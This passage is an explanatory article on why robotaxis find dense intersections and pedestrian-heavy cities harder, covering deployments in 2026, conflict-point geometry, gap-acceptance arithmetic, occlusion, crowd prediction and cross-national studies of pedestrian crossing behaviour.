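# Robotaxis at dense intersections and among pedestrians: why some cities are harder than others

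## Robotaxis, where they run and what "hard" can mean

A robotaxi is a car for hire that a computer drives, with no human driver needed inside its permitted area. Passengers order one through a phone app, as they would an Uber. Google started the best-known project in 2009 and in 2016 turned it into Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. In October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer the public rides with nobody at the wheel, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. By October 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the Chinese internet company Baidu run rival services.

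Robotaxi companies open in some cities years before others, and within a city they serve only some roads. The usual explanation is that some cities are harder to drive in because their junctions are more complicated, more people cross on foot, or drivers are less predictable. Testing that explanation requires knowing what a driving system has to do at a junction and what counts as hard.

### One car, one crossing

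Engineers usually split driving into three jobs. Perception finds what is around the car, prediction forecasts what those things will do, and planning chooses the car's path.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 miles an hour, about 11 metres a second, towards a busy crosswalk 50 metres away. The light is green. A woman stands at the kerb looking at her phone, two teenagers are hurrying to finish crossing, and a cyclist rides just ahead of the car on its right.

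Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras pick up colour and shape, including the traffic light. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar measures speed. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's and Zoox's also carry lidar. The software combines these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size, direction, speed and confidence level. The woman's entry might be "pedestrian, half a metre from the road, standing still, facing it". Whether it includes her phone depends on the system, and the later jobs generally can't use a detail that perception drops.

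The prediction step uses the list to estimate several possible futures for each object over the next few seconds, each with a probability. The teenagers will almost certainly be clear of the lane in two seconds. The woman might have an 85% chance of staying put and a 15% chance of stepping out. These futures depend on one another, since the cyclist may swerve into the car's lane if she steps out. Waymo has published a method for this, VectorNet, a neural network that treats lane lines and road users as connected points and models how they affect each other.

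The planner compares paths the car could take and scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. A car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate. At 11 metres a second, gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared takes about 31 metres, and hard braking of 6 takes about 10. So the car can watch the woman for another 19 metres, or 1.7 seconds, and still stop gently. If it waits longer, it may have to brake so hard that its passengers will dislike it and the driver behind may not expect it. A cautious planner therefore slows early, which also gives it more time to watch.

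The car's plan also affects its predictions. If the car slows down, the woman may take this as an invitation and cross; if it keeps its speed, she will probably wait. A good system therefore forecasts what she would do under each plan it is considering. The whole cycle repeats several times a second. Some newer systems train a single neural network to do most of this in one pass. These systems still have to do the same jobs, but it is harder to tell which one failed when something goes wrong.

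Errors pass down the same chain. If perception labels the woman a signpost, prediction will forecast with great confidence that she won't move, and the planner will maintain the car's speed even though the planner itself is working correctly. A system can also be too cautious. If it predicts that everyone standing near a kerb is likely to step out, the car will be very safe but will hardly move on a shopping street.

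### Where the car may drive, and who helps it

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which a driving system is designed to work. Operators generally start with a narrow one and widen it. Waymo began its Dallas service in February 2026 with people from an interest list. Nearly 150,000 of them had used it by 4 August, when Waymo opened it to everyone, according to the company's blog post *From the road* (2026). The service still excluded freeways, but Waymo was about to start driverless tests on them, which it called the last step before offering freeway routes to the public.

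An ODD can also shrink. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and on Highway 280 a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and nothing collided at the construction site, but it stopped freeway rides in every market that had them. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

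The order keeps Waymo's cars off freeways but still lets them use city streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). A newcomer would probably expect the reverse, since freeways have no crosswalks and almost nobody on foot, while the San Francisco junctions still open to Waymo are crowded.

The ODD is also easy to confuse with the area where a regulator allows driverless cars and the area where the company sells rides. Waymo has permission to drive without a human across all nine counties of the San Francisco Bay Area, but it offers rides in only about 350 square miles, a small part of that area. The remaining streets are not necessarily too difficult, because Waymo may lack depots there or expect few customers.

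A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the car during testing and can take over. Waymo calls these people "specialists", and in July 2026 it was preparing to take them out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026).

After the safety driver has gone, remote assistants can still interpret a scene for a stuck car or suggest a path. Waymo employs such staff in the United States and the Philippines. They do not steer, and Waymo says the car can accept or reject their guidance. If a delivery truck is standing in the robotaxi's lane just before the crosswalk with its hazard lights on, the software may be unable to tell whether the truck is parked or waiting for the light. An assistant can look at the camera images and reply that it is parked, and the car then decides when to pull around. This works when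 the car has already stopped, but it's little use when the woman with the phone steps off the kerb 12 metres ahead. The car has about a second to react, and an assistant, possibly on another continent, would first have to see the picture, so the software must handle such emergencies alone.

### Who runs without a driver in late 2026

Waymo has by far the largest American robotaxi service. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities on 2 September, when service had just opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Las Vegas followed on 14 September, bringing the total to 15, and Paoletto and Potter both give the same figure for November. Service areas keep growing after launch. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds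 nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Tesla runs cars with no human supervisor in eight places in Texas and Florida, but keeps a safety driver in every car in the Bay Area. Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, days after the US road safety agency allowed commercial use of its cars, which have no human controls (Reuters, *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). In September it added trips between the Strip and the airport (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026).

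Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third-quarter results, lists driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, driverless tests on Hong Kong's airport island and road tests in London. Several other companies, including Pony.ai and WeRide, run services in China and elsewhere.

| Operator | Rides with no human driver in the car | Qualification |
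|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Waiting list in Denver and Las Vegas; no freeway rides since November |
| Tesla | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Zoox | Las Vegas | Paid rides only since August 2026 |
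| Baidu Apollo Go | Shenzhen and Dubai, among others | The 30-city total includes cities where it only tests |

The totals are hard to compare because Waymo counts everything from San Francisco to San Jose as one area, while the Tesla figure counts Dallas and Fort Worth as two. A count of cities also doesn't show how much driving happens in them. Tesla's service area in Austin covers 690 square miles, compared with 150 for Waymo's. But Tesla's cars had driven about 3.3 million miles in total without a supervisor by October 2026, while Waymo was already driving 4 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) a week in March.

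### Three meanings of a hard city

People who call a city hard for robotaxis may mean that the cars crash more there, that they get stuck more, or that the company needs to do more work before it can remove the driver. A city can be hard in one of these senses but not another, and each has different flaws as a measure of difficulty.

**Hard on crashes.** The natural measure is the number of crashes of a given kind per million miles, compared with the rate for human drivers on the same streets. The comparison can reverse the ranking of cities. Suppose robotaxis have two injury crashes per million miles in one city, where human drivers have four, and one in a second city, where human drivers also have one. The first city is more dangerous for robotaxis, but they halve the human rate there and bring no improvement in the second. Either city could fairly be called harder, so anyone using the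 word should specify whether the standard is zero crashes or the local drivers. Crash counts also miss near misses and bad behaviour that happens to end well. The construction closure on Highway 101 would add nothing to Waymo's crash rate, but it contributed to the company losing its freeway service.

A city can be **hard on stoppages**, meaning that robotaxis there often stop where they shouldn't, block a lane or crosswalk, or need remote assistance. Stoppages and crashes partly trade off, since a planner that gives way to everyone near a kerb will hit fewer people but block more traffic. A city with narrow streets and dense crowds could therefore have a good crash record because the cars there keep stopping, so crash and stoppage rates are hard to interpret separately.

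A city can be **hard to open**, meaning that a lot of work is needed before the safety driver can leave: miles of testing, changes to the software and months of waiting. Elapsed time is the easiest part to observe, but it is a poor measure of how difficult a city's streets are. Waymo first tested without a driver in the Phoenix suburbs in late 2017 and needed almost three more years to open driverless rides there to the general public. In San Diego and Tampa, specialists were still in the cars in early July 2026, but anyone could hail a driverless ride by 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of that date. Phoenix took longer because Waymo was still learning to drive, not because the streets there are more difficult, and Waymo later applied what it had learned to Tampa.

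Permit rules also make cities harder to compare. California requires a permit before a company may remove the human driver, so Tesla's safety drivers in the Bay Area may reflect the state's rules at least as much as the traffic.

Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people in central China, shows that a city can be easy for robotaxis by one measure and hard by another. Baidu started a fully driverless commercial service there in August 2022, making Wuhan one of the first two Chinese cities to permit one. Judged by when service opened, it was an easy city. Three years later, Baidu's chief executive announced that each car there was earning enough to cover its direct running costs. Then, at the end of March 2026, many of the cars stopped abnormally, and commercial rides halted citywide. This account comes from *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* ("Can Wuhan's robotaxi model go nationwide?", 2026), an article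 on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. How far the service has recovered is unclear. According to 虎嗅网, some districts reopened in stages after months of corrections, but in November local officials were still describing road tests in one development zone as preparation for bringing commercial rides back in batches.

So Wuhan was easy to open but, for some months at least, about as bad as a city can be on stoppages. Its streets probably weren't to blame. When many cars stop at once, a shared fault in the software, the network or the dispatch system is a likelier cause than a difficult junction, which would stop cars one at a time. Baidu may also have got its early start there because the local authorities were willing rather than because the driving was simple. 虎嗅网 describes Wuhan's roads as complex, and lists driverless permits and the extent of open roads among the factors that decide how a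 service fares in a city.

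## Why intersections and pedestrians are hard: geometry, hidden people and negotiation

A difficult junction stops cars one at a time, and simple geometry and arithmetic explain much of the difficulty. A car has to cross other people's paths, often without a signal to stop them. Some of those people are hidden from the car, and others are watching it to decide what to do.

### Where paths cross

Traffic engineers begin with the conflict point, a spot where the paths of two road users meet. At a plain four-way junction with one lane in each direction, cars from each leg can turn left, go straight or turn right. The standard American count for this layout, from the US Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004), is 32 conflict points between vehicles: 16 crossings, 8 merges and 8 places where paths split. A three-way junction has only 9.

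Each arriving lane splits at two points and each departing lane takes in cars at two points, so an intersection with four legs has 8 splits and 8 merges. It also has 16 points where paths cross. Straight paths cross each other at 4 of these points. Each of the four left turns crosses two streams of straight traffic, which adds 8, and left turns from neighbouring legs cross each other at the other 4. So 12 of the 16 crossing points involve a left turn.

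Crosswalks add to the total. The 2004 guide has 16 conflict points between vehicles and pedestrians, four on each leg. FHWA's *A Safe System-Based Framework and Analytical Methodology for Assessing Intersections* (2021) gives six on each leg, which would make 24, because it splits the cars approaching a crosswalk into three streams by where they are about to go, while the older guide treats them as one. Cyclists have 24 conflict points in the 2004 guide, six of which don't exist for drivers. One of the six occurs when a cyclist is going straight on and a car to the left turns right. This conflict can begin well before the junction. In FHWA's *Improving Intersections for Pedestrians and Bicyclists Informational Guide* (2022), the zones where cycle lanes and traffic lanes mix typically start 100 to 350 feet from the centre.

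Extra lanes add conflict points if engineers count lane by lane. Where two roads with one lane each way meet, straight paths cross at 4 points. With two lanes each way they cross at 16, because each of the four lanes on one road crosses each of the four on the other. If engineers count by movement, as FHWA did in 2021, the total including turns stays at 32 however wide the roads are. A published figure for a large junction therefore means little without the counting method.

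A traffic signal removes many of these conflicts by giving crossing roads green lights at different times. But under permissive phasing, drivers turning left on green must find their own gap in oncoming traffic while pedestrians cross the road the drivers are turning into. Drivers turning right also cross the path of pedestrians. A robotaxi with a green light therefore can't assume its path is clear.

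For human drivers, more conflict points do tend to go with more crashes. Hummer's (2023) guide for North Carolina's transport department, *Selecting Optimum Intersection or Interchange Alternatives*, notes that a roundabout has only 8 vehicle conflict points, and vehicle paths don't cross at any of them. In the studies Hummer averages, replacing an ordinary signal with a one-lane roundabout cut crashes by about a quarter and injury crashes by more than half. Roundabouts also slow everyone down, so having fewer conflict points can't explain the whole drop. *Conflict Points*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), adds that a layout with more points isn't necessarily worse, because the distance between them also matters.

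The diagram doesn't show how many people use a junction, which is where cities differ most. FHWA's 2021 method measures exposure at each point by multiplying the two daily flows that meet there. If 500 people a day use a suburban crosswalk and 2,000 cars a day turn across it, the product is one million. A downtown crosswalk with 10,000 people and 4,000 turning cars has a product of 40 million, so the same geometry gives forty times the exposure. The method also estimates how likely a crash at each point is to kill or seriously injure someone, which depends heavily on speed. Dense centres usually have more pedestrians and slower cars than big suburban roads, so a robotaxi downtown will meet more conflicts, but each is less likely to be deadly.

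Every extra conflict is another chance for a driving system's rare error to cause a crash. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a crash as requiring a hazard on the road and, usually, a failure in the car's perception or driving decisions. A system with the same failure rate everywhere would still crash more often where hazards are more frequent.

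### Turning left across traffic

Cities often don't give left turns their own green arrow because the arrow takes time from everyone else. Hummer estimates that each main signal phase wastes about five seconds. A signal with arrows on both roads can typically give the main road's straight traffic a third of the cycle, compared with two-thirds for a signal with none. Many junctions therefore keep the unprotected left turn, a turn across oncoming traffic without its own signal phase. Where traffic keeps left, the equivalent is a right turn.

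The driver has to pick a gap in oncoming traffic. If oncoming cars arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of q per second, the chance that none arrives in the next t seconds is e^(−qt). At 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, q is one-third, and each additional second multiplies the chance by about 0.72. A cautious driver might want a gap of roughly 6 seconds, which has a chance of about 0.135.

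Suppose the road the car is turning into also has a crosswalk, used by 900 people an hour, and the car needs it clear for 4 seconds. The chance of that is e^(−1), or 0.37. The car needs both gaps at once, because if it takes the first and then finds somebody on the crosswalk, it has to stop sideways in the oncoming lane. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 0.05.

| Oncoming cars per hour | People crossing per hour | Chance of a 6-second gap in cars | Chance of a 4-second gap in people | Chance of both |
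|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 600 | 300 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 |
| 1,200 | 900 | 0.135 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1,200 | 1,800 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.02 |

The car can go more than half the time at the quiet junction in the top row, but it can take only one gap in fifty at the busiest. With 1,200 cars an hour and no pedestrians, the average wait for a 6-second gap is about 13 seconds. Adding 900 pedestrians an hour raises it to around 50 seconds, if each new gap in the cars counts as a fresh try. Many green lights don't last that long.

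These numbers are sensitive to gap acceptance, the driver's choice of how large a gap is enough. A planner that requires a 7-second gap instead of a 6-second one has 28% fewer chances to go when traffic is 1,200 cars an hour, but only 8% fewer at 300. So a safety margin that barely delays a car in a suburb can leave it stuck downtown.

The formula leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make the real turn easier. Upstream signals release cars in platoons, or dense bunches with long spaces between them, so a driver may see no gap for fifteen seconds and then an easy one. At the junction, the queue from the red light comes through first and scattered cars follow. Pedestrians also bunch up, mostly at the start of the walk signal, and ten people walking together block the car for little longer than two would. The biggest omission is that people react to the turning car. An oncoming driver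 may slow down and flash their lights, or a pedestrian may wave the car through.

Human drivers turning left must watch for oncoming cars in one direction and people on the crosswalk in another, and they can miss one while looking at the other. A robotaxi has a clear advantage here because its sensors cover every direction at once. But it also has to know where to wait before turning. According to Waymo's 2021 company post *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver*, the best place to wait differs from junction to junction, and the software adjusts it using past trips and the behaviour of other drivers. So part of the skill has to come from experience at a given junction or others like it.

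### People the car can't see yet

All of this assumes the car can see who is coming. A parked van, a hedge or a stopped bus can hide a person until they are almost in the lane. Engineers call this occlusion.

How the car can respond depends on its stopping distance, which includes the distance it rolls before the brakes take effect. The total is v × r + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, r its reaction time and a its braking rate. In an emergency, a good car can brake at about 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. At that rate, and with a reaction time of half a second, a car going 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres a second) rolls 5.6 metres and then brakes for 8.9, stopping in 14.5 metres. At 20 kilometres an hour (about 12 miles an hour), it stops in 5 metres. A human who takes a second and a half to react would need nearly 26 metres at the higher speed.

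Suppose a child runs out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. A robotaxi travelling at 25 miles an hour hits the child at about 18 miles an hour. At about 12 miles an hour (20 km/h), it stops with 5 metres to spare. Better software can't prevent the collision at the higher speed, because the child is hidden until the last moment and the braking rate depends on the tyres and road. The robotaxi can avoid it only by slowing down before the child appears.

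The formula also gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see. If somebody could appear 8 metres ahead, that speed is about 17 miles an hour. On a street with vans parked along both sides, a car that strictly followed this rule would drive slowly for the whole block and take perhaps twice as long as the drivers around it, even though almost none of the vans has anybody behind it. In practice a planner has to account for how likely a hidden person is and accept some small risk, set by the operator, of hitting one at low speed.

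Waymo wrote in its 2021 post that its cars might slow as they approach a partly hidden crosswalk, drive more cautiously at junctions on hilltops, and allow for people near vehicles with open doors. Hills and double-parked delivery vans are much more common in some cities than in others, so how much is hidden from a car varies by place more than a junction diagram would suggest.

Traffic also hides people. VTA, the transit agency for Santa Clara County in California, describes the "multiple-threat" crash on roads with several lanes, in which one car stops for a pedestrian and a second car going the same way passes it and hits the pedestrian. The stopped car usually blocks the second driver's view. At junctions, a queue of cars waiting to turn left can hide the oncoming lane from drivers turning left from the opposite direction.

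Robotaxis can hit people who cross away from junctions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

### Several futures for one person

The woman at the kerb with her phone was in plain view, but the car still had to allow a 15% chance that she would step out. A planner that assumed she would stay on the kerb would be wrong about one time in seven, with her in the road. Averaging the two possibilities doesn't work either. If she steps out at a normal walking pace, she will be about 2.8 metres into the road after two seconds. The weighted average puts her 0.4 metres into the road, where she won't be in either case. The system therefore has to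 plan for both possibilities, choosing a speed that suits the likely one but still lets the car stop if she steps out.

A pedestrian often has more than two plausible destinations. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at Caltech, Trautman (2013) forecast the movements of customers in a university cafeteria. Trautman used recordings to find where people lingered, such as the pizza counter or the drinks machine, how often they went from one place to another and how long they took. The forecast for each customer was a weighted mixture of smooth paths to every plausible destination. Each new observation shifted the weights. Without new observations, the range of possible positions widened at every step.

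A pedestrian's likely destination helps predict their path. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, note that most people who step into a road are heading for the spot directly opposite, and that someone running may be trying to catch a train. When several destinations remain likely, the forecast has to keep all of them until there is more evidence. Age and distraction also affect how people cross. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, a survey of decades of research, report that older people wait for longer gaps in traffic and that people distracted by phones and other devices are 75% more likely to miss things around them.

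The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the size of a crowd. If each of 10 people could move in 3 ways, there are 59,049 combinations, and with 20 people there are about 3.5 billion. No planner can score them all several times a second, so software works with a sample, as Trautman's did. Small risks also add up. If 20 people are standing at a kerb and each has a 2% chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is 33%. A planner that slowed at that level of risk would slow at nearly every busy corner.

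That 33% relies on the false assumption that the 20 people decide independently. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite a study in which people were more likely to break the rules when someone else did. They also found that groups pay less attention and often accept shorter gaps than people walking alone. So at a corner, usually either nobody crosses or several people cross together. A system that forecasts each person separately will predict too many lone walkers and too few sudden surges, which are harder for the car to handle.

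### The planner that finds no safe path

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, which can occur in dense crowds. Past a certain level of complexity, the robot's planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops. This is a failure because a usable path normally exists, as the people walking through the same crowd show.

Sharper forecasts of where people will walk aren't enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. Several research groups had tried them because, when forecasts are uncertain, the areas people might occupy can cover the whole floor and leave the robot no route. Trautman showed that sharper forecasts can't be enough by assuming perfect ones. The robot scores each route by adding its length to penalties for collisions. If it knows everyone's future path exactly, and those paths are fixed, it can only use the space they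 leave. As more people enter the same area, that space shrinks and even the best route's total keeps rising. Uncertainty makes this worse, since each person then takes up more of the floor. The mistake is treating the paths as fixed when people will move aside for each other.

If a car at a crosswalk without a signal has to wait for a 4-second gap between people who take no notice of it, the gap formula gives an average wait of 3 seconds at 900 people an hour, 50 seconds at 3,600 and 25 minutes at 7,200. Real crowds come in bunches, which would shorten the longer waits, but doubling the number of people can still turn a brief delay into a blocked street.

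Trautman considered two ways to build people's reactions into the forecast. The first assumes that everybody will give way to whatever path the robot chooses, and Trautman rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The second, which Trautman adopted, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everybody together. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then multiplies the probability of each combined future by a factor for every pair at every moment. The factor is 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room people like to keep and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. When two people are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When their paths collide, it falls to between 0.1 and 0.01, which makes that future very unlikely. This favours futures in which everybody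 adjusts their path a little, and the robot follows its own path in the most likely one. If someone keeps coming without giving way, the observations soon outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes round them.

The test consisted of 488 robot runs through the Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. Trautman's full method performed about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full method. A simpler planner that only reacted to whatever was nearest failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

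This is good evidence about cafeterias, but streets are different. The robot moved at walking pace and tracked people with overhead cameras, so they were rarely hidden from it, and when it wrongly expected someone to make way, the result was a bump. A car that makes the same mistake can kill someone. Streets also have kerbs and signals, and a red light for pedestrians is enough to end many freezes. The argument applies most directly to crosswalks without signals and to cars turning through people who have the walk signal.

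Some evidence suggests that people and drivers already cooperate in the way Trautman describes. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues, 2019) studied 284 crossings filmed from cars around Boston. In 34% of them, the driver slowed enough to give the pedestrian more time before they stepped in front of the car. The researchers infer that people tend to cross only once a car slows. This goes too far, since two-thirds of the crossings happened without that extra time, and the study had no footage of people who decided to wait. But slowing clearly works as a signal for some people, and a robotaxi's slowing would too, even if its planner was not designed to send one.

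### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

Trautman's robot freezes because it doesn't expect people to make room, but a robotaxi could also get stuck because people know it will make way for them. Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

A pedestrian at a crosswalk has to decide whether to step out in front of an approaching car. Let p be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car won't stop, B the value of crossing now instead of waiting, and C the harm of being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × C, which means that p must be below B/(B + C). If being hit is a million times worse than waiting, p has to be below about one in a million. Human drivers are sometimes drunk or looking at their phones, so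 people usually wait even when they have the right of way. A driverless car is never drunk and obeys the law, and a person who believes this can step out and make it brake. Millard-Ball (2016) argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for planners, that this makes trips through dense centres slow, and that cities then have to choose between fencing pedestrians off the road and giving them more of it.

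The argument holds only if, among other things, the car has room to stop. At 25 miles an hour, that means the pedestrian must step out at least 14.5 metres, or 1.3 seconds, ahead of it. People are poor judges of this. Terwilliger and colleagues also ran an online simulation in which 66 participants overestimated how long a car at 30 miles an hour would take to arrive. A pedestrian who trusts robotaxis completely but misjudges the distance could be hit even if the car does everything right.

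To take advantage of a robotaxi's caution, pedestrians must also be able to tell that it is driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that while driverless cars are still rare, people may be unsure what is driving and wait. This uncertainty gives less protection to a robotaxi covered in sensors, which is easy to recognise, than to one that looks like a private car.

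The car must also stop every time. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a Washington Post columnist's account of robotaxis that often didn't stop at one marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

Camara and Fox accept the argument and think cars will have to push back. If pedestrians always win, they reason, a car in a busy area makes no progress, so it may need to keep up a credible threat of hitting people or of doing them "some smaller negative utility". They model the encounter as a series of turns in which the car and the pedestrian approach the same spot, each weighing lost time against a crash. A real threat to hit people is hard to defend and would probably be illegal. In a milder version, the car edges forward to make standing in front of it uncomfortable, much as many human drivers already do. When they wrote, most game models of this kind had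 been tried only in simulation.

Cities could also fine people who block robotaxis, since the cars' cameras record them. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a commentary in the newsletter Changing Lanes, considers such fines but predicts that no Western city will adopt them. The law has been moving towards leniency, with Virginia, Denver, California and New York City all decriminalising jaywalking since 2020.

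Recent surveys partly support the theory. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two of them. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one, and among 589 people in China, those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross. However, in a survey described in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), only one of 153 people said they would cross immediately in front of a fully driverless car, while 41% would wait for it to stop. When the same car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians, 13 people would cross immediately and the share waiting for a full stop fell to 30%.

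These findings are consistent with each other if pedestrians act on their belief about p. Most people don't yet trust a driverless car enough to walk out in front of it, and anything that makes it clearer what the car will do makes them bolder. But all three surveys asked people what they would do around an imaginary car, when they faced no risk of being hit.

If Millard-Ball is right, a city could become harder for robotaxis as its residents get used to them, even while the software improves. The operator could then make its cars more assertive, which would raise p again, but also the chance of hitting someone who still expects the car to stop.

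## How pedestrians and drivers behave differently from city to city

A robotaxi predicts what people will do from how people behaved in its developers' recordings. If pedestrians in a new city cross in shorter gaps between cars, ignore more red lights or expect cars to give way, those predictions will be wrong there. How wrong they are depends on whether behavior varies more between cities than within them. Researchers have studied this with virtual-reality headsets, dashcam videos and street counts, and the methods sometimes give conflicting results.

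### The same virtual road in Germany and Japan

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which 60 people in Saarbrücken, a German city of about 180,000, and 60 in Tokyo crossed the same virtual road by walking or running across a room in headsets. Cars came from both directions at 30 kilometres an hour, with random gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Each person did 60 trials: 15 alone, 15 near a zebra crossing where the cars would stop for them, and 30 alongside virtual pedestrians.

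The participants in Tokyo were more cautious than those in Saarbrücken. Away from the zebra crossing, they typically waited 12.7 seconds, against 9.5 in Saarbrücken, and on average they took gaps roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds longer. A car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 2 to 3 metres in that time. The median gap was 6.5 seconds in both cities, but the bolder walkers differed. When people crossed alone, a quarter of crossings used a gap of 4.5 seconds or less in Saarbrücken, compared with 5.5 seconds or less in Tokyo. The bolder walkers matter most to a robotaxi because they step out when it has the least room to stop.

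Traffic and the presence of another pedestrian changed people's choices more than their country did. Germans who had let two gaps pass took gaps averaging 6.2 seconds, and those who had let five pass took gaps averaging 5.5. When a virtual pedestrian stepped into a 4-second gap, the German median fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5, although the boldest quarter of Japanese participants followed the virtual pedestrian and took gaps of 4.5 seconds or less. People may therefore cross more boldly on a crowded street in a cautious city than on a quiet street in a less cautious one.

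The researchers then trained models to predict which gap a person would take, whether they would use the zebra crossing, and what path they would follow. The inputs included how long the person had waited, how fast they walked and how many gaps they had let pass. They then tested each model on people in the other country. The table shows the results for small neural networks.

| Forecast | Germany, model trained there | Germany, model trained in Japan | Japan, model trained there | Japan, model trained in Germany |
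|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap taken (average error, seconds) | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Uses the zebra crossing (share correct) | 94.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path, forecast before the person steps out (average error, metres) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Path, forecast as the person steps out (average error, metres) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Using a model abroad increased its error in forecasting the gap by about a hundredth of a second, which is negligible beside its error of a full second at home. Wrong forecasts about the zebra crossing rose from about one in seventeen to one in eleven. Path forecasts got worse mainly when a model trained in Germany was used in Japan, where its error was 41% larger than the local model's. A model trained in Japan lost almost no accuracy in Germany.

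Nearly all of that extra error came from people who walked straight across instead of using the zebra crossing. For them the error doubled, from 0.68 metres to 1.38, or almost half the width of a traffic lane. Germans who skipped the zebra crossing still tended to walk close to it, so a model trained on them probably predicts the same path in Japan, where people crossed more directly. The extra error shrank when the model was also given the situation at the moment the person stepped out. A robotaxi updates its forecast several times a second, so it could correct some of these mistakes, though with less time left to brake.

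A single model trained on data from both countries did better on average than two national models on all three tasks. For predicting paths, adding each person's country to the inputs of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, made no difference. But first forecasting whether the person would use the zebra crossing cut the error by 13%.

The researchers got similar results when they repeated the comparison with participants of similar ages, and they attributed the differences to culture. But each country contributed only one city, Saarbrücken for Germany and Tokyo for Japan, so the differences could be specific to those cities rather than national. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of pedestrians in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey, by Solmazer, Pashkevich and others, which found that country-specific factors affect behaviour.

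Zhang and colleagues accept that people wearing headsets may cross differently than they would on a real street, and that the gaps between their virtual cars didn't follow the pattern of real traffic. The headset results are therefore better evidence about which group is more cautious than about how many seconds a robotaxi should expect in either city.

### Dashcam videos from 124 countries

Video of real streets avoids the headset problem and covers far more places. In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) analysed 3,389 hours of YouTube dashcam video from 124 countries and territories. Their software tracked each pedestrian and counted a crossing when someone moved from one side of the picture to the other. To convert pixels to metres, they assumed that everyone was of average height for their country. They measured walking speed and initiation time, which is how long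 a person stood still before setting off.

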